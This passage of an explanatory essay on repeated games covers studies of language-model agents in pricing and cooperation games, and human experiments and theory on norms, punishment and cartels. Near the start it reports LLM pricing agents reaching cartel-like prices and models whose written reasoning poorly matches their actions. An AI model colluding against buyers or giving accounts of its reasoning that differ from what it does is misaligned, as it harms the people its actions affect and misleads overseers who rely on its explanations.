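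Tran and Yu reproduced that pattern with a model that was told to consider only the current round and so had no reason to punish anyone. They then copied markets partway through a run, forced a price cut in one copy and compared the two. Of nine models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Models wrote about price wars far more often than they started them, so their written reasoning is poor evidence of what they would do.

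The same study shows that prices alone can prove little. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to maximise its profits against one of two scripted rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, and the other undercut the model in about half the rounds unless a costly price war deterred it.

| Trained against | Profit when paired with its own copy (competition = 1) | Response to a 10 per cent cut | Effect of the cut on the cheat's profit |
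|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies prices | 1.50 | none | gains 0.39 |
| A rival that undercuts | 1.49 | matches it in full | loses 0.18 |

Both versions charged twice their cost in nearly every round. Only the second could sustain a cartel, and it did so in four of nine training runs. Even in those four runs, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, so the behaviour was not an equilibrium either.

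The first version never encountered a price cut in training, because a rival that copies prices never cuts first. Learners face this difficulty in general, since punishment matters only after a deviation and players who have learned to cooperate rarely see one. The theory assumes that players have a plan for every history, but a learner's plan is reliable only for histories it has encountered often.

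### CoopEval

Prices in a simulated market leave room for argument about what the players are doing. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models simpler games with known equilibria. Their four games were:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs of the running example.
- **The traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.
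- **A trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the return. Sharing gives both 10, but keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor nothing.
- **A public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to contribute. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2.

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own total points. In the repeated version, another round followed each one with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. The models saw the actions from the last three rounds. Every combination of models played every game three times.

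Grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma and 5/8 in the trust game, so a δ of 0.8 is enough in all four. Friedman's theorem, which Tewolde and colleagues restate, covers all four games. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with several other arrangements. When partners changed, each player could see the current partner's past actions and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. A mediator was a third party that could act for any player who delegated the decision to it, under rules known in advance. A contract specified payments between the players that depended on their actions.

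In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more than average became more common.

| Arrangement | Average, all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, partner's record visible | 0.32 | – |
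| New partner each round, earlier partners' records also visible | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition clearly matters, since nearly all the models defected in one-shot games. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of them. But even with repetition, a population with equal shares of each model captured only 59 per cent of the possible gain, although cooperation was an equilibrium in every game. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

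The figure of 0.99 describes a population after its less successful members were eliminated. The models themselves did not learn. Six fixed entrants competed and no new ones could join, so the cycles that García and van Veelen describe, in which newcomers reintroduce defection, could not occur.

Showing a partner's full background lowered cooperation from 0.32 to 0.23. In theory it should help, because a player who sees only that somebody defected cannot tell whether that person was cheating or punishing a cheater, and punishers then lose their good reputation. The models may have handled the longer record poorly.

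Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma, using 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that cooperation under repetition barely changed. This is consistent with equilibrium play, even though the theory makes cooperation depend on patience. The critical discount factor is 1/2 and cooperation is risk-dominant from 2/3 upwards, so both standards predict cooperation at all three values. The result is also consistent with players simply cooperating with anyone they might meet again, however likely that is. Values of δ below 1/2, where players who respond to δ should defect, would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did not test any.

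There is some reason to suspect that the models follow the simple rule. The threshold belief falls from 0.43 at δ = 0.7 to 0.11 at δ = 0.9, and people tend to cooperate more as it falls, but the models apparently did not. When partners changed, the models even cooperated more at a lower δ, which no equilibrium argument predicts. The models' written reasons were mostly about their own payoffs and strategic equilibrium, which is evidence against the simple rule, but Tran and Yu's results on pricing agents are a reason not to give those explanations much weight.

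### A known last round

In theory, players do not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in such games. The prompt gave the number of rounds (ten), the payoffs and the full history, and used neutral labels for the two actions. The sample prompt in the paper does not tell the model what to aim for.

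Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of its choices.

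The models differ most clearly in the final rounds. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as backward induction prescribes. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, then never in the tenth, which looks like the reputation-building in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated most, began at close to 100 per cent and still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round. That is far more than people usually do, and no threat or promise can explain it.

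Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked four Chinese models to write complete strategies instead of choosing move by move. As with people who are asked for their strategies, this shows how a player would treat a defector. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, as instructed, and a separate program turned them into code for matches of 1,000 rounds. Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other but almost never with its aggressive ones, which earned less than half as much as a result. The cooperative strategies therefore made cooperation depend on the history, as the theory requires.

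Zúñiga Bolívar then let successful strategies spread in small populations that began with equal numbers of each type. Aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The average for the four Chinese models was 5 per cent, the same as for Western models in earlier work, so the developer again mattered more than the region.

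### Cooperation out of habit

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tests whether five open models, like people, cooperate less with changing partners than with a fixed one over 100 rounds. The models were told only that the game would last "many rounds", and were asked to maximise their total points while acting as a human with limited ability to calculate. In the human data, cooperation fell from 56 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners. The models have about seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence about how stronger models would behave.

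Newer models are similarly rigid in a different game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each round. The players knew there would be ten rounds. If the pool ended below the target of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. The basic prompt said that the group must reach the target and gave no personal goal.

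An equal split of the target is an equilibrium when the risk p is at least 1/2. Four of the five models contributed roughly that share at every positive p, including low values at which each player would have earned more if nobody had contributed. Four models also contributed when p was 0 and there was nothing to prevent. So groups of identical models looked cooperative and strategically sensible at high risk, but most would have contributed the same amount at any risk.

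Huynh and colleagues also grouped each model with five scripted players who never contributed, which put the target out of reach. Any contribution was then a loss, yet none of the models settled on contributing nothing. Some correctly identified which plan had the higher expected payoff at a given risk but did not change their contributions. When told that only their own final payment mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its equal share at high risk.

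## In what sense this is cooperation among selfish players

Game theorists often sum up the theory by saying that repetition lets selfish people cooperate. The argument for this claim has four premises.

1. Each player cares only about their own payoff.
2. Everyone sees what everyone else did, and the future matters enough to them.
3. The threats are credible, so players would carry out the punishments.
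4. Each player expects the others to follow the cooperative equilibrium.

The conclusion is that players can reach efficient outcomes without altruism, contracts or an authority.

The premises imply that nobody gains by abandoning cooperation, so they explain why it lasts but not how it starts. The fourth premise assumes that everyone already expects cooperation. If the players in the running example expected mutual defection instead, the other three premises could still be true, but nobody would cooperate.

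### Payoffs and self-interest

Payoffs represent everything a player cares about, so a player who maximises them need not be selfish. Two charities that each want to feed the people of their own region could face the same payoffs as in the running example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dilemma arises for a group whose members rationally pursue any goals. The theorems assume players whose goals differ, and selfish players are one example.

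Caring about the other player makes cooperation easier in the running example. Suppose each player adds a fraction a of the other's payoff to their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2a and mutual defection 1 + a, while a lone defector still gets 3 because the victim gets 0. The critical discount factor is

(1 − 2a)/(2 − a).

The minimum discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.50 for selfish players to 0.33 when each puts weight a = 0.2 on the other's payoff. At a = 1/2 it reaches zero, and the players are willing to cooperate even in a single meeting. Spiteful players with a = −0.2 would need 0.64. Mild altruism and a long future can therefore substitute for each other, and an observer who sees two people cooperate cannot tell how much each contributes.

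The first premise risks becoming empty. Binmore (2006) points out in *Why do people cooperate?* that one can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising something if the formula has enough parameters. His test is whether a formula fitted to people's choices in one situation predicts their choices in another. The claim that people maximise their own money at least makes predictions that can turn out wrong.

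### Testing whether altruists do the cooperating

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, studied whether generous people account for the cooperation in laboratory games. Their 278 participants, mostly students in the Boston area, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Always defecting was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, while the larger benefits allowed cooperative equilibria. Afterwards, participants received $6 and could give any part of it to a stranger who would get nothing else. Forty-five per cent of participants gave something.

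In sessions where cooperation was not an equilibrium, people who gave money cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more than those who kept it all. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the estimated difference was 4 points and could easily be due to chance, and those who kept all the money were, if anything, less likely to use the strategy of always defecting. This is what one would expect if selfish people cooperate when it is in their interest and only altruists cooperate otherwise.

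The contrast is tentative because only 72 people played the version without cooperative equilibria, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant only when Dreber and colleagues controlled for traits such as age and gender.

Dreber and colleagues also tried a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are behind. With the values they used, a lone defector in the running example would value the result at 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2, and a lone cooperator at 0 − 2 × 3 = −6. Such a player would cooperate in a single meeting only if about 90 per cent sure that the other would too. In the experiment's cooperative sessions, these players would do best to defect first and then copy their partner, but hardly anyone did that. Many participants instead waited for two or three defections before retaliating, which earned them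 a lot of money but often left them behind their partner. A model in which people simply value their partner's payoff fitted the low-benefit sessions better, but it predicted too much cooperation in the others.

When asked why they had cooperated, a large majority of players rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, doing the right thing or avoiding upset. People may misjudge their own motives, so the players' choices are better evidence than these answers.

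Dreber and colleagues cite two other experiments that varied whether players knew a round was the last. Players who cooperate for future rewards should stop in a round they know is the last, while those who simply like returning favours should carry on. In both cases the experimenters concluded that most participants were selfish. In a later experiment, altruism may have affected individuals' choices, but it did not affect how often pairs managed to cooperate. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, also thinks a mixture of learning and selfishness explains recent experiments better than social preferences do.

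These participants were strangers playing for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about friends or relatives. The unselfish minority can also still matter. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, workers rewarded generous employers with extra effort, apparently because they liked to reciprocate. Binmore notes that in 16 of the 26 final rounds in which workers could do this, they made the least possible effort instead. Binmore's model of such a market has eight employers and nine workers, each with a one-in-eight chance of being someone who reciprocates until anyone breaks the pattern. In one equilibrium, the selfish players imitate the reciprocators until the last rounds, much as the selfish player imitates tit-for-tat in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Selfish players do most of the cooperating in Binmore's model, but the cooperation depends on the belief that some players are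 not selfish.

### What "cooperative" means

Aumann calls a possible outcome cooperative if no player can guarantee a better one for themselves. In the running example, each player can guarantee 1 by always defecting, so mutual defection is cooperative by this definition. The table compares the definition with two other standards.

| Average payoffs | Neither player can guarantee more | Both do better than under mutual defection | Efficient |
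|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (mutual cooperation) | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5, 1.5 (cooperation half the time) | yes | yes | no |
| 2.5, 1 (player 1 takes the whole gain) | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1 (mutual defection) | yes | no | no |
| 3, 0 (player 1 always exploits player 2) | no | no | yes |

The definition is this broad because Aumann was thinking about contracts. If a court enforced agreements, players would not sign one that gave them less than they could guarantee alone, but they might sign any other. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain the same range of outcomes in equilibrium without a court. Aumann therefore describes repetition as an enforcement mechanism.

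John Nash proposed explaining cooperative game theory, which assumes binding agreements, in terms of players who each choose their own strategy. Aumann regards the folk theorems as an instance of this idea, known as the Nash program.

Repetition is still weaker than an enforceable contract. A contract would bind Rowena and Colin to an even split in a single meeting, while repetition requires a discount factor of at least 0.9 to sustain it. A contract also specifies one outcome, while the folk theorem allows a range of equilibrium outcomes.

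Aumann's 1959 theorem requires that no group gains by deviating together, and it uses a stricter notion, the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no group can guarantee all its members something better. Mutual defection is not in the core, because the two players together could get 2 each. The core of the running example contains only the efficient outcomes that give each player at least 1. Efficiency now follows, but only because the theorem assumes that players can coordinate a joint change of plan. Some games have no equilibrium that withstands group deviations.

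Everyday uses of "cooperation" differ from both of Aumann's notions. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Cooperation*, define it as joint action that benefits everyone who takes part, which includes paying taxes for public services and price-fixing by firms. Mutual cooperation in the running example fits this definition, but mutual defection does not. Cooperation can also mean keeping an agreement, but two firms can keep their prices high without speaking, as long as each correctly predicts how the other will respond to a price cut.

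In a third everyday sense, cooperation involves goodwill. Gintis (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that people cooperate partly because they care about others and value ethical behaviour for its own sake. A repeated-game equilibrium neither requires nor excludes such feelings. Two friends who would help each other anyway may be playing an equilibrium that would also hold between enemies.

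### Whether punishers would act

In the theory, players punish because the equilibrium makes it in their interest, for instance by rewarding them afterwards. Bowles and Gintis accept that this works for two people who see each other's actions. They doubt that it works in a larger group with a common project, where the only way to punish a free-rider is to stop contributing, which hurts everyone. Mistakes make this worse. If people accidentally fail to contribute 5 per cent of the time, a pair sees at least one apparent defection in about 10 per cent of rounds, and a group of twenty in about 64 per cent. In a simulation with a 4 per cent error rate and an effective discount factor of 0.96, fewer than half the members contributed in groups of four, and fewer than a fifth in groups of six.

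Bowles and Gintis describe a way to aim the punishment better, which Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd proposed. People contribute to an occasional group project and also help each other in pairs, and anyone who fails to contribute loses the right to help. Contributing is worthwhile as long as it costs no more than

(b(1 − ε) − c)/(1 − δ),

where b is the benefit of being helped, c the cost of helping, ε the error rate and δ the discount factor, including the chance of another round. Taking the running example's cost of 1 and benefit of 2, with 5 per cent errors and δ = 0.9, people would pay up to 9 towards the project. The difficulty is that everyone must know who deserves help. Gossip could spread this information, but Bowles and Gintis point out that selfish people have no reason to gossip honestly.

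They also argue that competition between groups gradually eliminates punishment. Suppose the staff in every firm stop cooperating after one apparent defection. A firm whose staff overlook one defection will earn more, so others copy it, and then a firm that overlooks two does better still. Punishing hurts the group that does it but benefits other groups, because fewer defectors might join them. This argument depends on people moving between groups, so it is weaker for an isolated village.

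Bowles and Gintis instead favour *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even at a net cost. They cite experiments in which people do this. In one, by Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions to a group project collapsed within about ten rounds without punishment, but people learned to cooperate when they could pay a small amount to impose a larger loss on free-riders. If payoffs are money, people do not pay to punish someone they will never meet again in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

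Binmore replies that a little anger is enough. In a model by Jakub Steiner, people are slightly annoyed by free-riders and punish only the worst one. The punishers share the burden, so each gives up very little, and nobody wants to be the only free-rider. Binmore adds that outside the laboratory, people in small communities watch their neighbours with almost no effort and may enjoy it, and that anyone who refuses to shun an offender risks disapproval too.

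Both sides now accept that many people have some concern for others, but they disagree about how much of it cooperation requires. The Fehr and Gächter result is hard to explain without any such concern, and Steiner's model shows that explaining it does not require much. Neither is enough to determine how much concern people have.

### How players would come to expect cooperation

Even if everyone would punish, players must still settle on the same equilibrium. Bowles and Gintis call the folk theorem an existence theorem because it proves that cooperative equilibria exist but doesn't show how players would find one. They compare it with the standard theory of markets, which relies on an imaginary auctioneer to set the prices at which supply equals demand. They argue that repeated-game theory needs a "choreographer" to coordinate the players, and that its theorists have never identified one.

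Shared culture could help selfish players settle on one equilibrium. The Nobel Prize committee recounts an informal experiment of Schelling's in which two people win a prize if they name the same positive whole number. Most choose 1. Schelling thought that theory alone could not predict such choices, any more than it could prove a joke funny. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson argues that ideas of justice can direct selfish people to one equilibrium in the same way.

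Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, treats social norms as a source of signals that tell people which action to take, as traffic lights do. Each person does best to obey if the others obey. The public lotteries in the folk theorems are signals of this kind, although the theorems include no account of where these lotteries come from. Gintis adds that norms often require people to act against their own interest when nobody can check, and that this takes a moral commitment. In a repeated-game equilibrium, a selfish player has no reason to be honest about something that others will never discover.

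Aumann argues that players don't need to work any of this out, because people have evolved mostly successful norms, through genes or culture, and evolution leads to equilibrium. This supports the claim that players reach some equilibrium, but not necessarily a cooperative one, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

Binmore gives the folk theorem a more specific role in explaining norms, which he treats as devices for choosing among the equilibria of the repeated games people play in everyday life. A norm survives only if following it is an equilibrium. Andreozzi illustrates this with Binmore's example of a shopkeeper who hands over a child's sweets after taking the money. The shopkeeper would say, truthfully, that this is the right thing to do. The game theorist would explain that shopkeepers who cheated would lose customers, so experience never teaches them to ignore their conscience.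 On this reading, the first premise concerns why a norm survives, and people can follow it from any motive.

Binmore gives a field example in which the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma in East Africa. Her assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, the village collections that pay for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously even though the game, unlike the real collections, had no punishment for free-riders. Ensminger suggested that they were following the rule they knew. She also reported that national and regional collections were corrupt, which fits the idea that the norm depends on neighbours enforcing it. This is one community, and Binmore does not know whether the Orma would have learned to contribute less with repetition, as Western participants usually do.

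Learning can also preserve threats that a calculating player would not carry out. Andreozzi describes a game in which one player divides 4 euros equally or keeps 3, and the other can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. If 90 per cent of people make equal offers and reject unequal ones, an unfair proposer earns an average of 0.30 euros instead of 2, and quickly learns to be fair. A responder who accepts unequal offers gains an average of only 0.10, so responders hardly learn to accept. Once all offers are equal, responders lose nothing by being ready to reject unequal ones. Real norms may survive without the third premise because people so rarely have to act on the threat.

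Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that folk-theorem equilibria are not dynamically stable in games with several players. Binmore answers that no deterministic strategy would meet this standard, which cannot mean that evolution has no effect. He expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. García and van Veelen's cycles in and out of cooperation suggest that he is too optimistic. The folk theorem explains which norms can last much better than it explains which norms a society will have.

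The theory also leaves out institutions. Bowles and Gintis point out that courts turn private accusations into public findings, and that police uniforms show others that a punishment is not just another offence. Both address the problems of observation that undermine the second premise, so players can most easily do without an authority where everyone already sees what happened.

### Who benefits

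Efficiency in a repeated game is measured only by the players' payoffs. In the two-firm market described earlier, a cartel raises the firms' combined profit by 0.028 per round, from 0.222 to 0.25. Buyers' gains, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they did pay, fall by 0.097, from 0.222 to 0.125. The cartel is an efficient cooperative outcome for the firms, and the grim trigger sustains it in the same way as it sustains honest dealing between neighbours.

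Cooperation is more clearly good when the players include everyone it affects, or when outsiders gain from it too. In the running example, mutual cooperation raises the players' total payoff from 2 to 4. If one can compare gains and losses between people, cooperation is worth having only if outsiders lose less than 2 in total. The Nobel Prize committee lists the World Trade Organization, medieval merchant guilds and the mafia among the institutions that repeated games help to explain.

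Aumann's own example is peace between nuclear powers, which benefits almost everyone. He credits the bombers that were always in the air during the Cold War with keeping that peace, and argues that disarming would have led to war. The comparison with repeated games is loose, however, because a nuclear war, unlike a trading partner's cheating, might leave no later rounds in which to punish the attacker or restore cooperation.

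Players themselves can also do badly, as player 2 does in the split of 2.5 and 1. The grim trigger can even enforce pointless customs. Suppose that each player must perform a public ritual that lowers their payoff by k in every round, and that if either player skips it or defects, the other defects forever. A player who follows the custom gets 2 − k per round, and one who breaks it gets at most 3 once and 1 from then on. Both will comply if k is at most 2δ − 1. At δ = 0.9, the ritual can waste up to 0.8 of the 1 that each gains from cooperating. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, finds that norms can also be stable in an evolutionary model even if they lower the payoffs of both individuals and their group.

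Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, is more hopeful about efficiency and fairness. In his theory, fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors to pick one of the many efficient equilibria of their repeated game. That would favour fair treatment of insiders but not of outsiders. Binmore remarks that an insider who treats an outsider as an insider risks losing insider status.

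The premises that explain cooperation also suggest how to break it up where it does harm. If the two firms in the cartel could hide price cuts from each other for five rounds instead of one, the minimum discount factor at which the grim trigger works would rise from 0.53 to 0.88. Publishing every seller's prices promptly can help buyers compare offers, but it also gives a cartel the observable history it needs.
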